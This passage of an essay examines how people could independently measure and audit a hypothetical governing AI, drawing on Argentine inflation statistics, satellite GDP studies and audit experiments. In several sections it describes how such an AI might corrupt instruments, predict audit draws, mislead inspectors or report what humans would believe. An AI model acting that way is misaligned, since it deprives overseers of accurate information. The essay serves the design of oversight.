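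An experiment could show how much the teaching matters. Human teachers would present the best honest case for full evenings to a random half of the residents and the best honest case for free evenings to the other half. A year later, interviewers would fully explain how the lessons worked and ask everyone which kind of evening they prefer. If 80 per cent of the first group prefer full evenings and 75 per cent of the second prefer free ones, at least 55 per cent of residents would have preferred whichever kind they had heard praised, and their approval is very weak evidence of which kind is better. If most people in both groups prefer free evenings, the year's lessons can't be the reason, although an earlier influence that both groups share still could be. The residents would have to consent in advance, and those who trust the AI most may see no reason to take part.

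## Measurement the governing AI does not control

A diary of visits, a retranslated letter and a delegate's report all depend on people being able to find out how residents live without relying on the governing AI. That requires independent measurement, and the independence can easily be only partial.

### Four jobs

To measure something, somebody has to choose the question, build the instrument, hold the data and analyse them. Suppose residents run their own survey of friendship in the twelve communities and let the AI do only one of these jobs.

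If the AI chooses the question, the residents' interviewers will ask carefully about sleep and income and learn nothing about friends. If it builds the instrument, it may list people who are usually at home in the evening to save the interviewers wasted trips, so the interviewers will rarely meet anyone whose evenings are full. If it holds the data, nobody can check a stored answer against what the resident said. If it analyses the data, it may adjust for free time, which removes most of the measured loss. In each case people do the other three jobs honestly, which makes the wrong figure easier to believe.

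Argentina's government interfered with all four. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) gives a timeline. In 2006, with inflation above 10 per cent, the government pressed the national statistics institute, INDEC, to reveal which shops its price collectors used. It also wanted INDEC to count the controlled prices of goods that those shops didn't have in stock. An official tried to get individual records protected by confidentiality laws. In early 2007 the government dismissed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index, and the monthly inflation rate fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February. In 2008 INDEC announced new weights, which decide how much each kind of spending counts.

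Officials may have needed to control only the last step, in which prices are combined into totals. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, suspects that they changed the totals and not the individual prices, because only a handful of people see the totals at the end of the process. If so, INDEC's collectors could have recorded correct prices for years without making the published index any more accurate.

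### Supermarket prices in five countries

Cavallo built a separate index from prices that supermarkets posted online. Between October 2007 and March 2011, a program visited supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day and recorded the price of everything on sale, about 20,000 products per shop. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as eggs or milk, and combined the categories into an index:

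S = Σ (wⱼ/W) · Iⱼ

Here Iⱼ is the price index for category j, wⱼ is the category's weight in the official index, and W is the sum of those weights. For Venezuela, he couldn't sort the products into official categories, so he used a simple average.

An index based on one supermarket's website in one city could easily be wrong, so the results from the four other countries matter as much as Argentina's. In Chile, annual inflation averaged 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent in the official figures for the same kinds of goods, and in Venezuela the averages were 27.43 and 29.38 per cent. The averages were also close in Brazil and Colombia. But in Argentina, inflation averaged 20.14 per cent online and 8.38 per cent officially.

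If online prices generally rose faster than prices in shops, or if one supermarket were too small a sample, the online index should have been wrong in other countries too. But it worked there, at inflation rates both well below and well above Argentina's. In Brazil, where the supermarket had only 15 per cent of the market, the index got the average inflation rate right but often missed the timing of rises and falls. In Argentina it closely matched the timing in the official figures but differed from them on the level of inflation, which isn't what one would expect from an unrepresentative shop.

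This validation assumes that the other four governments published roughly honest figures. They could all have been dishonest, but each would have had to falsify its figures by just enough to match the prices on a supermarket's website.

Argentine supermarkets might still have been unusual, so Cavallo checked other data. Prices at a small online shop for richer customers also rose much faster than the official index, as did the prices of the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. He then recreated the official basket of basic foods, using only 45 carefully matched goods. Its price had risen 91 per cent by March 2011, compared with 31 per cent for the official version. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008, the online price of this basket jumped, but the official price barely moved.

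Cavallo could closely reproduce Argentina's official index by taking a third of the inflation he observed online. This kind of distortion is hard to notice from the official series alone, because inflation still rises and falls when people expect it to. It also distorts other figures, such as the extreme poverty rate, which was 6.69 per cent when calculated with online prices for basic foods, compared with 2.5 per cent officially.

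### What the Argentine case depended on

Cavallo's index was mostly independent of the government, but it used official weights. This did little harm because the weights weren't the main problem. Using official weights would do much more harm under a governing AI that undervalues friendship, because residents who applied the AI's weights to their own measurements would also give friendship too little weight.

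Replacing the weights isn't simple either. Cavallo and Rigobon (2016), in *The Billion Prices Project*, note that websites show prices but not how much people buy, so weights have to come from official spending surveys or another source. They also explain that it helped to collect the data from abroad, because Argentina's government couldn't stop a program running outside the country. In 2011 it had begun fining local economists and pressing them to stop collecting prices.

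If one AI governs every community, there may be nowhere outside its control from which to collect data. It may also run the grocery deliveries and the websites that list their prices, in which case it could recognise a price-collecting program and show it different prices. Argentine shops had good reason to post real prices because customers had to pay them. Independent measurement is generally safer when it uses information that people need to be accurate for their own purposes.

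A government that can't alter an instrument can still alter what the instrument measures. In 2013 Argentina froze the prices of hundreds of products. It chose goods with a large weight in the price index, and brands and shops with large market shares. Similarly, if a resident sits on a bench and tallies doorstep conversations in pencil, the AI can't edit her count. But if it knows which street she has chosen, it can raise the count by leaving the people who live there free in the evenings.

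### Night lights and reported growth

Satellites can measure a country without its government's cooperation. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported economic growth with satellite records of changes in night-time light. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

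Light is only a rough guide to an economy's size, so Martinez didn't simply convert it into money. He asked whether the same growth in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. In its basic form, the method fits this equation:

ln(GDP) = β·ln(light) + γ·autocracy·ln(light) + δ·autocracy + country and year terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of an economy's output. The country terms account for lasting differences between countries, and the year terms account for anything that affects all of them in the same year, such as a change of satellite. β is how much reported GDP rises with light in a democracy, and γ is how much more it rises in an autocracy. If governments were equally honest and light tracked their economies equally well, γ would be zero. Martinez found that γ was positive and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth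 by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

In an earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez found that differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity or the skill of statistical offices couldn't explain the result. These checks matter because autocracies may grow in ways that produce less light, for example by pumping more oil instead of building suburbs. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections and in years of low growth. Among poor countries that had been eligible for a particular kind of foreign aid, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify and no longer had a reason to look poor.

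He also split GDP into its parts. The gap appeared in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on what the government tells them, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys and trading partners can partly confirm. This suggests that governments exaggerate less where somebody else has a figure to compare with theirs, which is encouraging for independent measurement.

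Another objection is that Martinez used the older satellite data, which *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson, 2021) shows are blurred, poorly calibrated and unable to record differences between very bright places. These faults would produce a false gap between autocracies and democracies only if they affected the two differently, but they could well change the size of the gap. The estimate also depends on the data and the definition of autocracy. In the earlier version, which used data only up to 2008, Martinez put the exaggeration in the most authoritarian regimes at 15 to 30 per cent.

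Better satellites may not solve the problem. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space*, compared three generations of sensors across 1,460 rural counties in China. In one village the newest sensors recorded twelve times as much light at the main crossroads as three kilometres away, while the oldest recorded 1.4 times as much. Yet the newer sensors didn't consistently predict rural output or household well-being better, probably because farming produces little light at night. Gibson and colleagues also note that lights show differences between places much better than changes over time, and Martinez's method depends on changes over time.

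His result is an average across many regimes, so it can't show that any particular figure is false. Researchers still disagree about whether China exaggerates its growth. An instrument that no government can tamper with may also fail to measure what people care about. A satellite passing over the twelve communities would probably record brighter evenings in those with the full schedule, because a lit sports hall is much easier to detect than two people talking on a doorstep.

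### How Argentines used figures they distrusted

Independent figures can also make distorted ones useful. Cavallo and colleagues describe how people should learn from both if they reason consistently:

π₁ = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂)·π₀ + ω₁·u + ω₂·(o − b₀)

A person starts with a belief π₀ about inflation, sees an unofficial figure u and an official figure o, and then forms a new belief π₁. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ depend on how precise she thinks each figure is. Before using the official figure, she subtracts b₀, the distortion she expects. If she thinks the government understates inflation by 10 percentage points, b₀ is −10, and she treats an official 10 per cent as 20 per cent.

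To test this, Cavallo and colleagues surveyed 3,138 Argentines online in December 2012. They told most respondents that inflation over the past year was 10, 20 or 30 per cent, according to either an official or an unofficial source, and then asked what respondents thought it had really been. Argentina had official and unofficial indicators close to all three figures, so the researchers didn't have to invent any. Respondents who received no figure answered 28.3 per cent on average.

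| Figure people received | Average answer if the source was official | Average answer if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

An official inflation figure of 10 per cent had almost the same effect as an unofficial figure of 20 per cent, and an official 20 per cent had almost the same effect as an unofficial 30 per cent. People used the official figures but seem to have added about 10 points to them, which was roughly the gap between official and unofficial inflation at the time.

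The respondents were richer and much better educated than most Argentines. Some may also have shifted their answers towards whatever number they had just read, and an earlier study by the same researchers suggests this could explain about half of such reactions. But this alone wouldn't explain why people gave higher answers when the same number came from the government.

Argentines were in a good position to correct the official inflation figures. They bought food every week, inflation was constantly in the news, and they could see from several unofficial indexes how large the distortion was. A person with only the official figure, who expected 20 per cent and read 10, couldn't have told whether inflation had slowed or the government had lied. Residents who have only the governing AI's figure for friendship would have the same problem, and they would have less experience of the average resident's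 friendships than shoppers have of prices.

Distrust can also make people doubt accurate good news. People reacted about twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, even from unofficial sources. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that years of false low figures may have made people suspicious of every low figure. Similarly, a governing AI that people had caught exaggerating its own performance might struggle to convince them of a real improvement.

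### When two instruments share a distortion

Two figures can also agree because they are wrong for the same reason. Let T be the true condition and m the distortion in the AI's figure, so that the AI publishes T + m. Suppose a second instrument carries a share k of that distortion and gives T + k·m. (This k is a proportion, unlike the k used earlier for distortion that rises with exposure.) The difference between the figures is

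(T + m) − (T + k·m) = (1 − k)·m

With m = 4 and k = 0.75, they differ by only 1 point.

A human-run survey could reproduce much of the AI's distortion without anyone noticing. It might use the AI's list of residents, its translation of the questions, or interviewers who learned in the AI's schools what a normal social life is. In the earlier example, where a 4-point distortion in the exposed communities cuts the published gap from 6 points to 2, such a survey could also understate the gap.

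| Share of the distortion in the second survey (k) | Harm according to the second survey | Disagreement with the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

At k = 0.75, people would see estimates of 2 and 3 and would probably conclude that the harm was small and the AI nearly right. They might not notice the disagreement. If each estimate has a random error of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4. The measured difference would then exceed two standard errors about 80 per cent of the time if the true difference were 4, but only about 10 per cent of the time if it were 1.

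k can't be calculated from the disagreement alone. A 1-point difference could mean a distortion of 1 point and a fully independent survey, or a distortion of 20 points and a survey that shares 95 per cent of it. Ten more surveys using the same list of residents would only measure the same 1-point difference more precisely.

The same problem arises in research on local government figures. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) used the relationship between national GDP and night lights to predict the GDP of individual prefectures. From 2011 to 2019, prefectures reported about 2.3 percentage points more than predicted, on average. But if the national figures were also too high, the predictions would be too high, and the true exaggeration would be larger than 2.3 points.

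Even Argentina's unofficial indexes weren't all independent of each other, although they used different methods and agreed closely. One of them, from a think tank that Bevacqua led after her dismissal, took some of its 2007 data from a provincial index and from a private firm, possibly the one that ran the online index. Cavallo and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the agreement.

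People can estimate k if they know the truth in a few cases. Cavallo's four matching countries served this purpose. Residents could do something similar with 100 households that consent. Neighbours would carefully count the visits to each household, and the ordinary interviewers would then survey the same homes. If the survey overstated visits most where schedules were fullest, residents would know that it shared the AI's distortion. They would have to choose the households without telling the AI, or it could take special care with them.

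### Reference communities

Even with a perfect instrument, comparing twelve communities can't reveal an error that affects them all equally. The comparison has to include a community that the error hasn't reached. A reference community, kept largely outside the AI's government, would serve this purpose. Dresden was an accidental reference community for research on the effects of West German television, because most of the area couldn't receive the broadcasts.

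One reference community isn't enough. If eleven communities follow the full schedule and one doesn't, the expected gap is still 6 points. But with the same variation between communities as before, the standard error is 4 × √(1/11 + 1), or about 4.2 points. The chance of observing a gap larger than two standard errors is only 29 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for three reference communities and 73 per cent for six. People would need to keep perhaps a quarter to a half of all communities outside the AI's government to have a good chance of detecting a fairly large harm.

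They would also have to keep those communities independent. At first, several of Argentina's provincial statistical offices published higher inflation figures than the national government did. The national government pressed them to stop, and Cavallo reports that seven provinces, which depended heavily on its money, announced they would no longer publish their own estimates. A reference community that relies on the governing AI for medicine or electricity could come under similar pressure. The AI wouldn't have to threaten it. If deliveries were often late, life there would be worse for reasons unrelated to how people spend their evenings, and the AI's own communities would look better by comparison.

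People who choose to live outside the AI's government will also differ from those who don't. They may be more religious, more suspicious, or closer to their neighbours. Choosing whole communities by lot would avoid this, though many residents would resent losing the AI's help because of a draw. Letting them move away would be fairer, but the people who stayed would again be unusual.

If the AI's medicine prevents one death a year per thousand people, a reference community of 50,000 that goes without it would have 50 extra deaths a year. Doctors stop a drug trial when one treatment is clearly better, and the same reasoning would require offering the medicine to everyone. Children born into the reference community would also be part of it without having agreed to be.

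Communities could give up less by refusing one policy at a time. One could accept the AI's medicine and reject its schedule, and another could do the reverse. The first would test the schedule at little risk to anyone's health, but only for errors that people already suspect. If the AI undervalues idle talk everywhere, its clinics may also rush patients through, and a community that uses them would be a poor comparison because the same error would still affect it. A few small communities might have to refuse nearly everything, and they should probably consist of adults who know what they are giving up and can leave at any time.

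Reference communities would also preserve skills. Residents who have never planned a survey can't easily tell whether the AI has planned one well. Members of reference communities, who would still do such work themselves, could build instruments for the other communities and interview their residents. They also wouldn't have learned from the AI what counts as a full life.

### Sensors that machines maintain

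People who keep some independent instruments will probably want the AI's help in improving them. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes where this could lead. In the story, aligning AI is somewhat harder than he expected, but society handles AI more competently than he expected.

In the story, when automated businesses find ways to look successful without being so, people sensibly add sensors and auditors and train the systems to avoid the problems they have found. This works for a while. But the businesses become too fast and complicated for people to follow, so the sensors and auditors have to become more complicated too, and eventually machines build and maintain all of them. People still see reports that everything is going well, but they can no longer check the reports without relying on machines.

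Of the four jobs, people may keep choosing the questions long after they have handed over the instruments, the data and the analysis. Each handover can be reasonable, because the AI does the job better on every test that people know how to run. Requiring people to keep some crude instruments would protect against this, but they would have to pay for measurements that look obviously worse than the AI's.

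Christiano's story describes many competing AI systems, not a single government, and he didn't present it as the future he thought most likely. One of those systems might at least expose another, whereas a governing AI that maintained every sensor would have no rival to expose it.

### Getting an AI to report what it knows

If people can't measure something themselves, they might ask the AI. An AI that plans everyone's evenings probably knows how lonely people are, even if no survey measures it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) is about how to train an AI to report such knowledge honestly. It is by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded.

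Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video would look fine, but the AI might know that the diamond was gone. People could train a "reporter", a part of the system that uses the AI's internal workings to answer questions, and reward it for correct answers in cases where they were sure of the truth.

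A reporter that reports what the AI knows and one that predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe, and gives that as its answer, could do equally well in this training. Their answers differ only when the evidence misleads people, and people can't use those cases for training because they would mark the wrong answer as correct.

The same thing could happen with friendship. Residents might train a reporter on households that human interviewers had visited and reward it for matching the interviewers' assessments. For the woman who rates her friendships at 75 because she has forgotten the visits that stopped, an accurate reporter would say that she has lost most of her company, while one that copied the interviewers would say that she is doing well.

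More sensors would leave fewer situations in which people are fooled. A second camera, for example, might show the back of the picture. But ARC argues that a sufficiently capable AI might find ways of tampering that escape every sensor. People place sensors to catch the tricks they can think of, and a superintelligence could use a trick they don't understand. The instruments might then all agree and all be wrong, which is the case of k = 1.

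Training might favour the honest reporter because it doesn't have to model what people believe, which could make it simpler. But an AI may represent the world in concepts very unlike ours, and translating them into plain answers could be harder than predicting what a person would say. ARC was looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so its counterexamples show what could go wrong but not how often it would.

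An honest reporter would also solve only part of the problem. It could report to residents that chance meetings had fallen by a third, which would be very useful if nobody had counted them, but it couldn't report what the meetings were worth if the AI was mistaken about their value.

### Does independent measurement help where people need it?

These arguments suggest that independent measurement would work only where it was unnecessary. An AI that needs checking can corrupt the instruments, and one that leaves them alone seems trustworthy enough not to need checking.

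The first half of the dilemma is wrong about an AI that is honest but mistaken. Such an AI leaves the instruments alone because it has nothing to hide, but it still fills everyone's evenings because it undervalues what they lose. It might even help people build a better survey. It badly needs checking, and independent measurement is a good way to check it.

An AI that seeks good-looking results has more reason to interfere with a measurement that affects its score. It has little reason to interfere with a resident's count of doorstep conversations until people start judging it by that count. Then it has a reason to change the count, or to arrange conversations on the street where she sits. People could keep some measurements out of its training and any formal assessment, but they would eventually want to act on what they found, and a capable AI would notice.

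The second half of the dilemma is strongest for an AI that hides its aims. Even such an AI might be able to corrupt one instrument secretly but not all of them. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of secretly corrupting any one instrument. If people maintain twenty instruments separately and the AI's failures are independent, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one attempt fails. If one system maintains all twenty, the AI may need to succeed only once, with a 5 per cent chance of failure. A superintelligence's chance of secretly corrupting one instrument might be so close to 100 per cent that having twenty wouldn't help much. Nobody knows, and it would probably depend on how physically simple the instruments were.

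To see how much a result should change residents' minds, suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the schedule is harmless, a 40 per cent chance that it does 6 points of harm under an honest AI, and a 10 per cent chance that it does the same harm under an AI that corrupts the instruments so that everything looks harmless. They compare six scheduled communities with six others and look for a gap of more than two standard errors.

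| Possibility | Before the survey | If it finds no such gap | If it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 50% | 70% | 3% |
| Harm, honest AI | 40% | 16% | 96% |
| Harm, corrupted instruments | 10% | 14% | 1% |

If the survey finds no gap, the chance of harm falls from 50 to 30 per cent, which is useful reassurance. But the chance falls only because an honest mistake is less likely, and the chance of corrupted instruments rises slightly. If the survey finds a gap, people can be fairly sure that the harm is real and that the AI didn't hide it, unless it wanted them to find it.

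## Auditing bodies run by people

Independent instruments are of little use to residents unless someone compares the readings with the governing AI's figures and reports the differences. This would be the job of an auditing body, a human-run institution that checks the AI's figures and conduct.

Suppose the AI publishes the average number of visits that residents receive each week. Auditors would draw a sample of the household records behind that average, travel to the communities and count the visits again, perhaps by asking each household to keep a diary for two weeks. If a count didn't match the record, they would ask the AI to explain the difference. They could ask twice, weeks apart and in different words, and have the AI forecast the next counts before they collected them. Then they would publish the records, the recounts and the AI's answers together, so that residents could check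 the auditors' conclusions themselves.

Checking records would catch false figures but not value errors, so auditors would also have to examine what the AI chose to measure and how much weight it gave each measure. An auditor who checks 150 records and finds them all accurate has good evidence that the AI counts honestly, but might then be tempted to end the audit without examining those choices.

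### How many records to check

Auditors can't check everything, but they don't have to. If a share p of the records is false and auditors draw n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of the records are false, 150 draws will include at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. That chance is almost the same whether the draws come from the records of all 600,000 residents or from those of a single community of 50,000.

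Finding a false record is easier than estimating how many there are. If 3 of the 150 sampled records are false, the true share could plausibly be between 0.4 and 5.7 per cent. If none is false, up to about 2 per cent of the whole file, or 12,000 residents' records, could still be false.

The formula also assumes that the AI can't predict the draw and that auditors can recognize a false record. An AI that can predict the draw only has to correct the records that auditors will see to avoid detection. If either assumption fails, the auditors' chance of success falls by almost exactly the same amount.

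| Share of the draw that the AI predicts, or share of false records that auditors fail to recognise | Chance of finding a false record in 150 draws |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| 90 per cent | 26% |
| 99 per cent | 3% |
| All | 0% |

A larger sample can make up for a partial failure. With 90 per cent in the first column, 1,500 draws would bring the chance back to 95 per cent. No sample is large enough if the AI predicts every draw or the auditors recognise nothing.

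To keep the selection unpredictable, auditors should draw lots by hand to choose which records to check, as communities would to choose delegates. They should do this only after the AI has handed over a fixed copy of every record.

A sample drawn from the AI's file also misses anyone the file leaves out. Checking a sample of Soviet death records would not have revealed the infant deaths that officials never registered. Auditors therefore need to look for some of the people named in the file, and also visit some homes and check whether the people there appear in it.

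### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution each year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors presumably saved money by skipping some measurements.

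For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, the researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

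Under the old arrangement, many auditors were making figures up. For smoke and dust from boilers, they reported 73 per cent of plants as just within the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it) and 7 per cent as over it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 19 per cent were just within the limit and 59 per cent were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due to choosing more honest firms.

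The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few very high readings at plants under the old arrangement account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

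They tested the reforms together, so they couldn't separate the effect of each one, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. An auditor on a generous flat fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats his readings, and repeating them does little if his next job depends on a reputation for leniency.

A governing AI could have a similar hold over its auditors without hiring them. It allots medical appointments and school places, so an auditor whose mother is waiting for an operation has a reason to be lenient, even if residents pay his salary from a fund the AI can't access. He may fear retaliation even if the AI would never retaliate. Auditors would be safer if they got such services from people, perhaps in a reference community. A second team should also repeat some of their measurements, because residents need to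 know whether auditors are inventing figures too.

### When more inspections help little

Another experiment in Gujarat, run at the same time, is a warning against simply adding checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) doubled the rate at which government inspectors visited some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. Inspectors found more extreme violators when they chose where to go. They visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' model, an inspection the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

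Inspectors should go where they suspect trouble. But under a governing AI, most of the clues would come from the AI's own records, and an AI with something to hide could supply clues that lead inspectors elsewhere. An auditing body could send some auditors where residents' complaints suggest problems and others to homes chosen at random. The first group would probably find more problems, but only the random visits would show how common the problems are.

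### Roads in Java and lotteries in Brazil

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to build a road with government money. A random group learned before construction began that state auditors would definitely come. In the rest, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. When the roads were finished, engineers dug into them to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent.

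Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent to almost 20 per cent. Olken thinks so much stayed missing partly because the auditors mostly found faulty procedures and seldom found evidence that would prove a crime. Project officials in the audited villages also gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives, which suggests they partly replaced one kind of corruption with another.

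Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but had no measurable effect on missing spending overall. Anonymous comment forms sometimes reduced it, but only when schools handed out all the forms, so that village leaders couldn't steer them to their supporters. Residents under a governing AI would similarly need a complaint channel that the AI doesn't run.

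Brazil has run audits on a much larger scale. Its federal government picks municipalities by public lottery and checks how they spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities facing their first audit with those that had been audited before, and found about 8 per cent less corruption in the second group. A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action by 20 per cent.

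The 8 per cent reduction looks small next to the effects in Gujarat and Java, but it measures only what changed after an earlier audit. Both groups of municipalities faced the same chance of an audit in the next draw, so the figure doesn't capture the difference between having an audit programme and having none. Avis and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the reduction to politicians' fear of legal and other consequences beyond losing an election.

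The Brazilian programme is also a good model for organising an audit. By February 2015 it had reached 1,949 municipalities. After each lottery, the central office randomly selects which projects to inspect, and the auditors can't add others without its approval. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks in each place. The office recruits auditors by competitive examination and pays them well. It publishes their findings online and sends the findings to prosecutors. News of the results also spreads. In places with local media, corruption fell by about 7.5 per cent for each additional neighbouring municipality audited.

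But Avis and colleagues found no evidence that the audits reduced mismanagement. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that managerial practices improved for four years after an audit, though only in highly corrupt municipalities. An honest AI that fills everyone's evenings is more like a bad manager than a thief. It sincerely thinks its schedule is good for people, so exposure, which can frighten a thief, gives it no reason to change the schedule.

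### Formal independence

An auditing body with excellent methods can still fail if the institution it audits can appoint or dismiss its members, cut its budget or choose its methods. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a statement of principles from the international organisation of state audit offices, addresses all four powers. It calls for audit offices to set their own programme of work and to be able to request money directly from whoever decides the national budget. It also calls for constitutions to guarantee members' independence and specify how they can be removed, and for a supreme court to protect the office from interference. It leaves the method of appointment to each country's constitution.

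The later Mexico Declaration adds security of tenure and legal immunity for audit heads in the normal course of their work, according to IDI's *INTOSAI publications related to SAI Independence*. The UN General Assembly has encouraged states to apply both declarations in ways consistent with their national institutions, which leaves governments considerable discretion in how they do so.

These protections depend on the court being independent of the government. In the twelve communities, the AI settles disputes between communities, so auditors with a complaint against the AI could have to bring it to the AI. They would need human judges, and the judges would need the same protections as the auditors.

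### Three heads of statistics

Formal independence did not protect Andreas Georgiou, who led Greece's statistical authority, ELSTAT, from prosecution. In November 2010 he sent corrected figures for the country's deficit and debt to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the 2009 deficit. A court cleared him of this for the third time in 2019, according to Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*.

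In a parallel case, a court convicted Georgiou in 2017 of violating his duty because he hadn't put the corrected figures to a vote of ELSTAT's board before sending them (Amstat News, *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*, 2023). He received a two-year suspended prison sentence. His lawyer compared this to being charged over a fatal car accident and convicted of not renewing a driving licence, Courthouse News reported. On the same day, a European Commission spokeswoman said it had full confidence in ELSTAT's data from 2010 onwards. ISI (2025), an international association of statisticians, says Georgiou followed the European code of practice on professional independence.

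He was also convicted of simple slander, which in Greece can mean saying something true that damages a person's reputation. In May 2023, Greece's supreme court annulled an appeal court's ruling against him in the slander case, according to Amstat News (2023). In March 2023, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that his trial for violation of duty was unfair. The supreme court later reopened the violation of duty case and annulled the conviction in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

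So prosecutors could pursue Georgiou for years without showing that his figures were wrong, because an alleged breach of procedure was enough for a case. Requiring a vote before publication can help catch a head's mistakes, but publishing the method so that others can repeat the calculation would be a better check on the size of a deficit. Georgiou also got help from a court outside Greece, and people under a single governing AI may have no outside court to turn to.

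In August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and sharply lowered its estimates for the two previous months. He accused her of rigging the figures without offering evidence. Statistical offices routinely revise early estimates as late responses arrive from employers, so even an honest office regularly publishes changes that a suspicious leader can object to. The dismissal couldn't change the figures already published, but her successors will know that she was fired after publishing unwelcome ones.

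Argentina's case was about the choice of method. In February 2026 Marco Lavagna resigned as head of INDEC, the statistics institute whose inflation figures had been so unreliable after 2007, eight days before it was due to publish inflation by a new formula, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina's INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. The existing index used a basket of goods and services from 2004, while the new one used a 2017–18 basket that gave more weight to services and transport. One research centre estimated that the new index would have added 11 per cent to total inflation since December 2023.

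Economy minister Luis Caputo said that Lavagna had resigned because the government wouldn't adopt the new index until the fall in inflation was fully consolidated. Caputo worried that people would attribute any further fall to the change of method. Publishing both indexes side by side would have dealt with this reasonable concern. Waiting for low inflation before changing the index makes the choice of method depend on the result.

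Nothing in the Buenos Aires Herald's report suggests that anyone altered price data this time, and Lavagna's replacement had been INDEC's technical director since 2018. But the Herald also reported that the tourism department stopped paying for INDEC's tourism figures after they embarrassed the government by showing Argentines spending heavily abroad. A governing AI could likewise stop funding an auditing body's survey of friendship without removing anyone from their post.

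### Auditors who know less than the AI

The audits in Gujarat, Java and Brazil all relied on investigators who could find out the truth if they were willing to look. An engineer, for example, can dig up a road and see how much gravel is in it. People auditing a superintelligence might be willing to look and still not understand what they see.

Even so, they could verify a lot unaided. They could count visits, time trams, add up an index and confirm that a letter arrived. Checking something is also often easier than producing it. No auditor could plan the evenings of 600,000 people, but anyone can see from two friends' timetables that they no longer share a free hour.

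Suppose the AI replies that giving the two friends a shared hour, and doing the same for everyone like them, would disrupt clinic staffing and cause forty extra deaths a year. Auditors can't observe those deaths, because they would happen only under a schedule nobody has tried. The auditors could ask for a trial in a few randomly chosen communities, but they couldn't do this for every such claim. They should at least publish a list of the claims they accepted on trust, so residents know how much of the audit rests on the AI's word.

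Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people overseeing AI must understand enough to recognise when to step in and have enough control to do so. If they lack either, they are responsible for preventing harm they can't prevent, and everyone else wrongly believes that people are in charge. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields, and it doesn't test whether people can oversee a system far more capable than themselves.

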